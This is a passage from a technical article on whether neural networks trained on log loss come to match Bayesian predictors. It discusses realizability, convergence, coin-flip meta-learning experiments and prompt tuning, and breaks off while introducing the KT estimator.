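# When neural networks trained on log loss match Bayesian predictors: realizability, expressivity and convergence

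## What a Bayesian predictor is, and when log loss leads a network to one

A Bayesian predictor forecasts the next item in a sequence by averaging the forecasts of a set of possible explanations, each weighted by its probability given the items so far. Statisticians have long used such predictors on small problems, where they can list the explanations and compute the average. A neural network instead has a large set of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's forecasts score well on example data. Large language models are first trained this way. The usual score is log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to each item that actually came next, summed over the sequence.

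If the training sequences come from many different sources, the forecaster with the lowest expected log loss is the Bayesian predictor for that collection of sources. A network trained on log loss may therefore come to match that predictor's outputs even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. Whether a particular network does so depends on its architecture, its training, and the inputs people later give it.

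### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag in which every bias is equally common, so that the probability $\theta$ of heads is uniform between 0 and 1. This uniform distribution is the prior. In this setting it is also called the task distribution, since each coin is a task and the distribution gives the chance of drawing it. The coin then lands heads seven times and tails three times. By Bayes' rule, the updated distribution, called the posterior, has density proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$. It peaks at 0.7, but more than half of its probability lies below that value.

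The posterior predictive is the probability of heads on the next flip, averaged over the posterior:

$$P(\text{heads}\mid 7\text{ heads}, 3\text{ tails})=\frac{\int_0^1 \theta\cdot\theta^7(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^7(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta}=\frac{8}{12}\approx 0.667.$$

After $h$ heads in $n$ flips the same integrals give $(h+1)/(n+2)$, a formula known as Laplace's rule.

The Bayesian mixture, written ξ, gives the same prediction without a posterior. It is the probability of a whole sequence, averaged over the prior. Any particular order of seven heads and three tails has probability 1/1320 under ξ, and those ten flips followed by one more head have probability 1/1980. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 2/3 again. A system that assigns the right probabilities to whole sequences therefore makes the right predictions, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to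 a distribution over biases.

The obvious alternative is to forecast the raw frequency of heads, 0.7. Averaged over the coins that could have produced these ten flips, this gives a log loss only about 0.0026 nats higher than the 8/12 from Laplace's rule (the nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms). But after a single head, the raw frequency is 1, so tails gets probability zero. The next flip is tails one time in three, and the log loss is then infinite. Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3 at that point.

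Regret is the extra log loss compared with a predictor that knows the true source. For a finite or countable list of sources, the mixture $\xi(x)=\sum_\tau w(\tau)\,\tau(x)$ is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as each of them. Taking logarithms shows that the regret against source τ never exceeds $\log(1/w(\tau))$. With 1,024 equally likely sources, the limit is 6.9 nats in total, however long the sequence runs. Under a continuous prior, no single bias has positive weight, and the regret grows roughly as half the logarithm of the sequence length. If $w(\tau)=0$, the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing. A prior that gives positive weight to the source of the test data is called well-specified.

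### How log loss singles out the mixture

Meta-training means training one network across many tasks, in a loop:

1. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Draw a task from the task distribution.
3. Generate a sequence from that task.
4. Adjust the weights a little to reduce the log loss on the sequence.

The network receives the sequence and never the identity of the task. As far as its inputs go, then, the training data are simply draws from ξ. Write $\pi(x)$ for the probability that the network gives to a whole sequence $x$. Adding and subtracting $\log \xi(x)$ inside the expected loss yields

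$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}[-\log \pi(x)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}[-\log \xi(x)]}_{\text{entropy of }\xi}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\!\left[\log\frac{\xi(x)}{\pi(x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\pi)}.$$

The entropy does not depend on the network. The KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with π when the data come from ξ. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals ξ, so ξ is the unique minimiser. A network that reaches it also gives the right next-symbol probabilities, because those are ratios of sequence probabilities, such as 1/1980 divided by 1/1320.

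Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) set out this argument for networks with memory in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) trace its statistical core to Aitchison, who proved in 1975 that, averaged over draws from the prior, no distribution gives future observations a higher expected log-likelihood than the posterior predictive does. Ortega and colleagues added the observation that an ordinary training loop optimises this quantity by sampling, so nobody has to compute the average over tasks.

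Ortega and colleagues illustrated this with the coin. They trained a network of 20 LSTM cells (an LSTM is a recurrent network, which carries a memory state from one symbol to the next) on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten flips long. An exact predictor needs only the counts of heads and tails, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads should lead to the same state. When they projected the trained network's memory states onto two dimensions, the states formed a lattice that, judged by eye, was much like the grid of counts. The theorem is about the network's outputs, and they also note that log loss does not force a network to use the smallest possible set of states and that different random starting weights can produce different internal mechanisms.

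The KL divergence over whole sequences also splits into a sum over positions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim\xi}\big[\Delta(x_{<t})\big],\qquad \Delta(x_{<t})=\mathrm{KL}\big(\xi(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big).$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the context, the symbols before position $t$. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) call Δ the amortisation gap in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. "Amortised" means that training does the work of Bayesian inference in advance, so that a single pass through the network then gives the result. The gap measures how far that result is from the exact one at a given context.

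### The conditions

None of this guarantees that a real network has a small gap. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, state two requirements outright, realizability and convergence. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* adds a requirement on the test data. Put together:

- **Realizability:** some setting of the network's weights reproduces the posterior predictive.
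- **Convergence:** training reaches weights that minimise the expected log loss over the task distribution.
- **On-distribution inputs:** the training distribution gives the test inputs enough probability for training to have constrained the outputs there.

Binz and colleagues discuss only the requirements on the network and its training. They regard expressivity, the range of functions an architecture can represent, as "not too problematic", since wide enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function. That argument is less convincing when sequences can grow longer. They also write that they know of no theorem that would guarantee convergence, and their caution on this point still looks right.

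### Why universal approximation does not settle realizability

A universal approximation theorem shows that large enough networks of a given type can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain as closely as desired. Such theorems also exist for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) proved one for networks of fixed width and unrestricted depth, and *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) proved one for a single layer. Both theorems apply to a fixed sequence length, and the network may depend on that length.

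That order matters because a Bayesian predictor is a single rule for sequences of every length. Laplace's rule, for example, applies to ten flips and to ten thousand. A trained network also has one fixed set of weights, but a theorem of the form "for every length there is a network" does not rule out needing a larger network for each greater length.

The number of situations a network must distinguish grows with sequence length at a rate that depends on the source. For coin flips, there are only $n+1$ after $n$ flips, one for each possible number of heads. Ortega and colleagues point out that when contexts do not merge in this way, the number grows exponentially with length. For binary sequences of length 20, it exceeds a million. The same approximation theorem applies to both kinds of source at any fixed length, so it can't be used to identify which sources are harder.

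*Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a single transformer, with weights that do not depend on length, to approximate a rule at every length at once. The result applies to inputs whose tokens behave like samples from a curve, taken at finer steps as the sequence lengthens, with a common bound on how quickly the curves may vary. For these inputs, the condition is that the rule's outputs approach a continuous limit as the steps shrink.

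Physical measurements can fit this description, but coin flips can't, because neighbouring flips can differ by 1 no matter how long the sequence is. Furuya and colleagues explicitly exclude strings of symbols that grow without limit, and their experiments use text embeddings as a contrast to physical signals. Most of the Bayesian comparisons rest on discrete sources, so realizability still has to be established for each of those sources separately.

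### Why no general theorem guarantees convergence

Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimiser, but in simple settings it often seems to hold approximately. Binz and colleagues use the example of a biologist who measures three insects of a new species at 16, 12 and 15 cm. Species' mean lengths vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The sample average is 14.3 cm, but the exact posterior predictive is centred at about 13.8 cm because the prior pulls it towards 10. Binz and colleagues trained a recurrent network on simulated species, and its predictive distributions closely resembled the exact ones.

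Still, no guarantee can cover all networks and all sources, because some functions are easy to represent but very hard to learn. The standard example is parity, the function that indicates whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) shows how a network with one hidden layer of slightly more than $3d/2$ units can compute any parity of $d$ bits exactly. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that training one-hidden-layer networks of this kind by gradient descent with small random perturbations fails to learn any fixed parity above some minimal size.

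Parity becomes a prediction problem if a source emits $d$ fair coin flips followed by their parity bit. The exact predictor gives probability 1/2 to each flip and then predicts the last bit with certainty. A network that has not learned parity gives probability 1/2 to the last bit too, which adds $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ nats of loss on every sequence. Shoshani and Shamir's proof does not extend to transformers reading such sequences, so it is no evidence that a transformer would fail here. The proof does rule out a convergence theorem with no restrictions on the network or source.

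Training can get stuck for reasons other than bad local minima, which are points from which every small change increases the loss. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines tensor networks, models that multiply together many small arrays, here arranged in a tree. A very small network of this kind can represent parity, and a theorem rules out the relevant kind of bad local minimum. Gradient descent still cannot learn the class of parities in polynomially many steps. From one half-learned state, there is a path that lowers the loss, but its order is at least $n/2$ for $n$ bits, so the loss is almost flat near that state.

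Positive results exist for narrow cases. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that training a single-layer transformer on logistic regression problems converges at a linear rate. But the transformer is trained to match the output of gradient descent, so this is not convergence to a posterior predictive. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) has a guarantee that holds only for starting weights near the optimum and for linear attention, a simplification of the softmax attention in ordinary transformers.

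### Finite data, and the parts of the gap

Perfect optimisation can also produce the wrong predictor. The derivation above takes an expectation over all sequences that the task distribution could produce, but a training set contains finitely many. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) explains that log loss on a fixed dataset is lowest when the network reproduces the empirical distribution, giving each sequence a probability equal to its share of the dataset.

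For 100 coin flips there are about $10^{30}$ possible sequences, so even a billion samples leave out nearly all of them. A network that matched the empirical distribution would have memorised the samples. Given a prefix that occurs once in the data, it would predict the recorded continuation with certainty, which is the same mistake as relying on raw frequencies after a single head. "Fully converged" therefore has to refer to the expected loss rather than the loss on the dataset. As the number of samples grows, the empirical distribution approaches ξ and the difference between the two losses fades. Researchers who simulate their tasks can also draw fresh sequences at every step, so that each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. This isn't possible when training repeatedly on a fixed body of text. Networks with limited data often do far better than memorisation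 would suggest, but this is due to their architecture and training procedure, since memorising would give a lower loss on the dataset.

The total shortfall now separates into parts. Let $L$ be the expected log loss, $\pi^*$ the best predictor the architecture can represent, $\hat\pi$ the one with the lowest loss on the training set, and $\pi_\theta$ the one that training actually returns. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\pi^*)}_{\text{representation}}+\underbrace{L(\hat\pi)-L(\pi^*)}_{\text{finite data}}+\underbrace{L(\pi_\theta)-L(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

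*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* attributes the amortisation gap to the same sources, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, calls them approximation, statistical and optimisation error. As written here, the optimisation term can be negative, because a network that stops training before memorising its dataset may predict new sequences better than the exact minimiser. The survey measures optimisation error on the training loss, where it cannot be negative.

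Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, put rates on two of these parts. In-context learning is their term, and the common one, for adapting to a task from the input alone while the weights stay fixed. Their setting is regression with squared loss, where a similar identity holds: the risk equals a "Bayes gap", the average squared distance from the exact Bayesian prediction, plus a posterior variance that no network can remove. For a simplified transformer that averages features of the examples it has read, with $m$ features and $N$ training prompts of $p$ examples each, they bound the expected Bayes gap, up to logarithmic factors, by

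$$m^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac{1}{N},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of one example and α measures how smooth the exact predictor is. Adding features shrinks the representation term and raises the demand for data. There is no optimisation term, because the bound applies to the exact minimiser of the training loss and simply assumes that training finds it.

Their experiments used a more ordinary GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks for which the Bayesian answer can be computed. The gap generally shrank as $N$ or $p$ grew. A curve that combined both quantities as the theory suggests explained 91% of the variation in the gap, compared with 3% for a curve in $N$ alone and under 2% for one in $p$ alone. Wakayama and Suzuki take this as support for the general form of the bound, but not for its exact exponents. Bounds that also allow for imperfect optimisation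 are still missing, and the 2026 review of algorithmic compression lists them among the open problems.

### Where the loss leaves predictions free

The total gap weights each context by its probability under ξ. A mistake in a context that almost never occurs therefore adds almost nothing to the gap, and training hardly corrects it.

Suppose a task distribution contains only coins with biases between 0.4 and 0.6. A run of 50 heads then has a probability below one in a hundred billion. The exact predictor is still well defined after such a run, and it forecasts heads with probability of about 0.59, since no coin has a bias above 0.6. If a network forecast 0.99 instead, its gap at that context would be about 1.2 nats, but the expected training loss would rise by around a hundred-billionth of a nat at most, so no feasible amount of training would reveal the error.

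If ξ assigns a context zero probability, the loss contains no term for it. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, tested this case with a transformer trained on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then gave it prompts such as "abaa", which cannot begin any such string. In 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 runs, the network's completion still had equal numbers of a's and b's. They also trained two models with an extra loss term, which encouraged this behaviour in one and discouraged it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on the impossible prompts, so the log loss does not explain the 43.7% figure.

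Reizinger and colleagues also proved a version of this result for contexts that are merely rare. They used a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are sources whose output depends on a state the observer cannot see. Earlier work had shown that the exact predictor for this mixture learns from examples in its prompt. They proved that another distribution can be arbitrarily close to the mixture in KL divergence and still give the wrong answer on sufficiently long prompts. A predictor can therefore have a very low average loss and a large amortisation gap on the prompts of interest.

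Wakayama and Suzuki bound the effect of a milder change, in which the distribution of inputs shifts while the tasks and the noise stay the same. The Bayes gap changes by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the old and new distributions of prompts. The constant of proportionality depends on how sharply the exact predictor and the trained network respond to small changes in their inputs, so the guarantee is weak for a very sensitive network. Sequences longer than any in training are a separate problem. Ortega and colleagues noted in 2019 that a network's behaviour on them depends on how it happens to generalise.

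### Other meanings of "realizable" and "Bayesian"

Researchers use "realizable" in two senses. Ortega and colleagues first use it to mean that the true source is among the hypotheses, and a few pages later to mean that the network's function class contains the minimiser of the loss. Calling the first condition a well-specified prior and reserving "realizability" for the second avoids confusion.

Either property can hold without the other. Suppose the task distribution holds just two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and the test coin is fair. A network might reproduce the Bayesian predictor for this distribution exactly. That predictor soon settles near 0.2 or 0.8, switches whenever the balance of heads and tails tips the other way, and keeps losing up to 0.22 nats per flip relative to predicting 0.5. Conversely, a uniform prior includes every coin, but a network that keeps no record of past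 flips cannot represent the resulting predictor, Laplace's rule (Genewein and colleagues proved in 2023 that memory is necessary in general).

When the prior is badly specified, the network also tends to see unfamiliar inputs. Under the two-coin distribution, five heads in ten flips occur in about 2.6% of training sequences, often enough for a network to learn the right response. Fifty heads in a hundred flips have a probability of around $10^{-11}$. So on long sequences from a fair coin, the exact predictor is wrong about the coin, and the network may no longer follow the exact predictor.

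"Bayesian" is ambiguous too. A Bayesian neural network, in the usual sense, has a prior over its weights. The training set updates this prior to a posterior, and the network's forecast averages over many weight settings. The predictors discussed here have a single set of weights, found by ordinary gradient descent and then frozen. Their prior is over tasks, and their posterior depends on the input sequence. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, locate the adaptation in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes while reading its input. For example, reading seven heads and three tails changes the activations but not the weights.

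## Coin flips: an exact match, and inputs that break it

For a coin of unknown bias, the exact posterior predictive is a fraction calculated from two counts, so researchers can compare it with a trained network's prediction at every flip. Small networks come very close to it. But a network also accepts inputs that are neither heads nor tails, and on these it can behave in ways that Bayes' rule does not describe.

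### Fourteen tasks with known answers

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained small LSTMs on fourteen tasks whose exact solutions are known. The ten prediction tasks used three kinds of coin with different priors over the bias, three kinds of three-sided die, two sources of exponentially distributed numbers and two of Gaussian numbers. The other four tasks were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs and tries to maximize its total reward. Every episode lasted 20 steps. The layers were 32 units wide for prediction and 256 for bandits. Three units were enough in principle for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks took longer to train and converged less smoothly.

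For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues summed the amortisation gap (the KL divergence from the exact prediction to the network's) over each episode and averaged the totals over 500 episodes. For coins with a uniform prior, the median over ten training runs fell from 3.18 nats before training to 0.006 nats after it, or about 0.0003 nats per flip. A predictor that always forecasts 1/2 would score 2.7 nats. On the other nine prediction tasks, the trained networks had gaps between 0.001 and 0.066 nats.

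In bandit tasks, policies that choose different levers can be equally good, so Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards instead. The difference in reward from the optimal agent was 0.08 to 0.42 before training, depending on the task, and at most 0.01 afterwards.

The ten runs started from different random weights. To see whether the networks learned the same predictor, Mikulik and colleagues computed the distance between every pair of networks, and between each network and the exact predictor, at intervals during training. The networks behaved differently early on, then all approached the exact predictor in much the same way. Their predictions became accurate at some positions in the sequence before others. No theorem guaranteed that the networks would converge, but they did every time on tasks of this size.

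Mikulik and colleagues also tried networks that could not represent the solution because they had no memory and received only the last few observations. With short windows, these networks did far worse than the LSTMs. For the uniform coin, the best forecast from only the latest flip is 2/3 for whichever side just came up, which would lose about 1.6 nats over 20 flips relative to the exact predictor. Widening the window to the whole episode almost closed the gap with the LSTMs on some tasks, including the dice, but on others performance levelled off below the LSTM's. Those networks received everything they needed, so the remaining shortfall must have come from their size or their training.

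Mikulik and colleagues trained the LSTMs on 20 steps, and the networks still tracked the exact solution when run for 30. This is some evidence that they learned a rule that carries over to longer sequences, though ten extra steps is a mild test.

### Whether the network keeps count

Matching outputs do not show how the network computes them. The exact predictor for coins keeps two counts, which are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they retain everything in the past that matters for predicting the future. Ortega and colleagues had predicted that a fully trained network would track sufficient statistics in its memory, but they had judged the resemblance by eye, whereas Mikulik and colleagues measured it.

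They treated both predictors as state machines. A state machine has a state $s$, a rule $g$ that updates the state after each input $x$, and a rule $f$ that produces an output. One machine $M$ simulates another machine $N$ if some map $\phi$ from the states of $N$ to those of $M$ satisfies

$$\phi\big(g_N(x,s)\big)=g_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad f_N(x,s)=f_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big)$$

for every state $s$ that $N$ can reach and every input $x$. In words, translating the state and then processing an input gives the same result as processing the input and then translating, and the outputs agree throughout. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

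A trained network will not satisfy these equations exactly, so the test is approximate. For coins it runs as follows:

1. Feed the same 500 sequences to the network and to the exact predictor, and record the state of each after every flip. The network's state is a list of 64 numbers, and the exact predictor's is the two counts.
2. Reduce the 64 numbers to two, by keeping the two directions in which the network's states vary most. For the uniform coin these account for 94% of the variance.
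3. Fit a map from the reduced states to the counts. The map is itself a small neural network.
4. On 500 new sequences, measure how far the mapped states are from the true counts, and how far the forecasts computed from the mapped states are from the network's own.
5. Do the same in reverse. Fit a map from the counts to the reduced states, put the result into the network's memory with every other direction set to its average, and compare the forecast that comes out with the exact one.

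Steps 3 and 4 read the counts out of the network, and step 5 writes them in. Reading worked much better than writing:

| Task | Output error when reading counts out | Output error when writing counts in |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, uniform prior | 0.0006 | 0.030 |
| Coin, prior favouring tails | 0.0002 | 0.156 |
| Three-sided die, uniform prior | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Gaussian, noisy observations | 0.010 | 0.111 |
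| Gaussian, less noisy observations | 0.013 | 0.746 |

For the Gaussian tasks, the sufficient statistics are a mean and a precision instead of counts. The errors are medians over ten runs.

Mikulik and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to networks storing more than they need, which log loss does not penalize. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same counts, but they may leave the network in two slightly different states. If so, a map from states to counts can send both to "two heads, one tail", but a map from counts to states can return only one state and must be wrong for at least one sequence. Some of the error may also come from step 5, which keeps only some directions of the network's state and discards the rest.

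So the test shows that a small map can recover the counts from a trained network's memory, but not that the network works by updating two counters. In the published reviews from NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, one reviewer found this part unconvincing because a flexible fitted map might do some of the computation itself. The bandit results partly support that doubt. With uniform priors on both levers, the error in the recovered counts was 0.036 for untrained networks and 0.023 for trained ones, and on another bandit task training raised it from 0.028 to 0.040. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large untrained network already gives almost every history its own state, from which a fitted map can calculate the counts. On the uniform coin, however, training cut the error from 0.343 to 0.031, so it did organise the memory on that task.

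The imperfect match for bandits may also depend on what the network is trained to do. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) repeated the test on a two-armed bandit with predictive modules added to the agent, and state and output errors fell in both directions. This makes sense because an agent trained only on reward needs to retain only enough information to choose the right lever.

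### What the reviewers thought the tasks could show

The submitted abstract described meta-learning as "a general technique" for approximating Bayes-optimal agents, including on tasks with no known tractable model. One reviewer objected that learning a two-armed bandit from 100 million trials is no evidence for that. In a bandit, the best decision is a smooth, simple function of the sufficient statistics. Programs for chess and Go search ahead because this isn't true of those games. The published abstract says meta-learning "might serve as" such a technique.

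Another reviewer asked why anyone would expect these networks not to be Bayes-optimal on such easy problems, and pointed out that each network was tested only on the task distribution it was trained on. This reviewer suspected that the states that failed to match might lead to different behaviour on new tasks. The reviewer who distrusted the fitted map wanted the test applied to an agent with a very short memory. The final paper reports how well such agents perform, but not how they score on the state-matching test.

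These objections seem right about the scope of the result. A coin has two sufficient statistics and a one-line formula for the Bayesian prediction, so success there is weak evidence about language models, whose prior nobody knows. But the experiments do show that realizability, convergence and on-distribution inputs can all hold at once in an ordinary network, and that the gap between its predictions and the Bayesian predictor's is then tiny.

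### Steering a trained network with six flips

If a network has become the Bayesian predictor for a range of coins, a suitable prefix, or prompt, placed before the flips to be predicted should narrow its predictions to one of those coins. In their 2025 paper on prompt tuning, Genewein and colleagues tested this with an LSTM and a one-layer transformer, both trained on 100-flip sequences from coins with uniformly distributed bias. They kept the weights fixed and searched for six-flip prefixes that would make the networks predict a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads.

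There are only 64 possible prefixes of six real flips, so they tried them all. The best one for the exact predictor is one head and five tails, which moves its first forecast to 2/8, or 0.25. But the posterior is still broad after six flips, so later flips keep changing the forecast. Over the next 50 flips, the exact predictor's expected regret is about 0.6 nats, compared with 1.5 nats without a prefix. A longer prefix does better, and after 100 flips, 20 of them heads, the regret over the next 50 is only about 0.04 nats. Genewein and colleagues show more generally that if the target is a single task with positive weight under the prior, a long enough sequence of ordinary symbols makes the Bayesian predictor nearly optimal for it.

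Six flips were too few for the trained networks as well, and even the best of the 64 prefixes left them short of optimal.

### Prefixes that are not flips

The network's first layer turns each symbol, heads or tails, into a vector of 128 numbers, so coin flips use only two of the possible vectors. Soft prompting skips the symbols and supplies vectors directly, with values chosen by gradient descent. Genewein and colleagues tuned six such vectors, 768 numbers in total, on sequences from the 0.2 coin.

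With this prefix, both networks predicted the coin as well as a predictor that knows its bias over the 50 flips used in tuning, and they did only slightly worse by flip 200. Genewein and colleagues also tried two more limited kinds of prefix, made of blends of heads and tails or of arbitrary pairs of numbers passed through the first layer, but neither reached the optimum. In plots of the networks' internal states, soft prefixes moved the transformer well outside the region that real flips lead to, but its predictions stayed stable afterwards.

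Bayes' rule can't be applied to these inputs, because it needs the probability that each coin would have produced the observation, and the coins produce only heads and tails. Without a likelihood, there is no posterior for the network to match. The training loss never included such vectors either. The network still returns a forecast because its arithmetic works on any list of 128 numbers, and gradient descent can search for lists that happen to have a useful effect.

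A transformer with random weights has learned no prior over coins, so it contains no Bayesian predictor to condition. Even so, six tuned vectors brought an untrained transformer close to the exact predictor for coins of uniformly random bias, and close to the exact predictor for an equal mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. Some gap remained, and performance worsened quickly after 50 flips. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, although the trained LSTM and trained transformer had behaved alike.

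The result is less surprising if tuning the prefix counts as training. Gradient descent lowered the expected log loss on the target distribution by adjusting 768 numbers instead of the weights, and the Bayesian predictor for the target still minimises that loss. The account of prompting as Bayesian updating cannot explain how much a random transformer can do once those numbers are set.

### Why no sequence of flips produces a two-coin predictor

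Suppose the target is now a coin that has bias 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. No prefix prepares the exact predictor for this pair, even though the uniform prior covers both biases.

After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the posterior under a uniform prior is proportional to $\theta^h(1-\theta)^t$. This function never has more than one peak, but the target needs two. The peak narrows as the prefix gets longer, and the posterior variance is at most about $1/(4n)$ after $n$ flips.

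The forecasts for the first two flips already show the problem. The two-coin predictor starts at 0.5. If the first flip is heads, the probability that the coin is the 0.8 one rises to 0.8, and the next forecast is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. To start at 0.5, the uniform-prior predictor needs a prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails, say $h$ of each. Its forecast after one further head is then

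$$\frac{h+2}{2h+3},$$

which equals 0.667 when $h=0$ and falls towards 0.5 as $h$ grows. It never reaches 0.68. The two-coin prior has a variance of 0.09, the uniform prior has a variance of only 0.083, and balanced prefixes make it smaller still.

The predictors diverge further on longer sequences. For the two-coin predictor, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are $4^{h-t}$, so its forecast depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. After ten of each, one more head still moves its forecast from 0.5 to 0.68, whereas the uniform-prior predictor's forecast moves only to 12/23, or about 0.52.

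This limit comes from the prior, not from prompting itself. If the training distribution had contained only coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, the predictor would need no prefix. Genewein and colleagues construct an artificial set of sources for which a prefix works like a program that specifies any desired mixture of coins.

In experiments on the trained networks, no prefix reached the two-coin optimum. Soft prefixes helped but fell short, and using 25 vectors instead of six made little difference. The proof covers only real flips, so the failure of soft prefixes is an experimental finding. Retraining all the weights did reach the optimum for both architectures. So did LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the attention layer, on the transformer, and two of the three methods that retrain only the input or output layer on the LSTM. But the changed network is no longer a predictor for coins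 in general.

### The best prompt depends on the prior

Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, searched exhaustively for the best prompts for exact predictors and for trained networks. For the exact predictor with a uniform prior, the best prompt was empty when the target was an equal mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. It was three heads and three tails for biases of 1/3 and 2/3, and eleven of each for 2/5 and 3/5. In these last two cases, the best prompt is the balanced prefix whose posterior has the same variance as the target mixture.

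Even for a single coin, a typical sample of its flips is often not the best prompt. Wenliang and colleagues considered a prior over two coins, with probabilities of heads 0.2 and 0.7, and a target of 0.7. The best prompt is all heads, because heads are the strongest evidence against the 0.2 coin. Five heads bring the forecast to 0.699, while the more representative three heads and two tails bring it only to 0.629. Someone who didn't know the prior would have little reason to try all heads to get a forecast of 70% heads.

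The best prompt also depends on how many flips are to be predicted. With a uniform prior, a 0.7 coin, and at most ten flips in the prompt, the best prompt for predicting one flip is six heads and two tails, since $(6+1)/(8+2)$ is exactly 0.7. For predicting ten flips, it is seven heads and three tails. The first forecast is slightly off, but the larger counts make later forecasts less sensitive to chance.

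Wenliang and colleagues found a similar effect with bandits. They trained predictors on records of play by agents of varying skill, then prompted them with eight actions and their rewards. The best prompts contained little exploration and mostly repeated the lever that gave rewards. With these prompts, the predictors earned more reward than with demonstrations by the most skilled agent, and as much as with expert demonstrations four times as long.

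Finding the best prompt is harder on a trained network, even when the network's average gap is close to zero. For the prior with coins 0.2 and 0.7, searches on transformers over prompts of up to ten flips often failed to return all heads, even with large samples of the target coin. Nine heads and ten heads both bring the exact forecast within 0.00001 of 0.7, so a tiny error in the network or an unrepresentative sample can change which prompt ranks first. Under a uniform prior, the best prompts stood out more clearly, and searches on the networks found them about as reliably as searches on the exact predictor.

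Wenliang and colleagues caution that a network can beat the exact predictor on a particular coin, even though the exact predictor has the lowest expected loss over the whole task distribution. Under a uniform prior, the exact predictor's first forecast is 0.5. A network that forecasts 0.51 does slightly worse on average but better on every coin whose chance of heads is above about 0.505. A small average gap therefore does not show how the network compares with the exact predictor on any one coin.

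## Coins whose bias changes without warning

The coins considered so far kept one bias for the whole sequence, so an early flip was as informative as a recent one. In their 2023 paper, Genewein and colleagues instead used binary sequences made up of segments, each with its own bias, and nothing marks where a new segment begins.

Pooling all the flips can produce very poor forecasts when the bias changes. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 times in 100 flips. A coin with a 0.1 chance of heads then replaces it and lands heads twice in 20 flips. Laplace's rule applied to all 120 flips forecasts heads with probability 0.76, and its expected log loss on the next flip is about 1 nat higher than if it had forecast the true bias. Applied to only the last 20 flips, the rule forecasts 0.14, and the excess loss is less than 0.01 nats.

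But a predictor given only the flips can't determine for certain whether or when a switch happened. The ideal predictor therefore averages over every way of cutting the sequence into segments. For each segmentation, it computes a forecast from the flips in the current segment and weights that forecast by the segmentation's posterior probability. A sequence of 256 flips has 255 places where a switch could fall, and so $2^{255}$ segmentations, or about $6\times10^{76}$. That is too many to list, but for some priors over switching points, algorithms can compute the average exactly.

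### The exact algorithms

Within a segment, these algorithms use the KT estimator, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov. It is the posterior predictive for a coin whose bias has prior density proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, which favours biases near 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the forecast is

$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{h+\tfrac12}{n+1}.$$

After seven heads and three tails, the KT estimator gives heads a probability of 7.5/11, or 0.682, compared with 0.667 from Laplace's rule. After a single head, it gives 0.75. Its regret over $n$ flips against any fixed bias is at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n+1$ bits, which is 5 bits (3.5 nats) for 256 flips.

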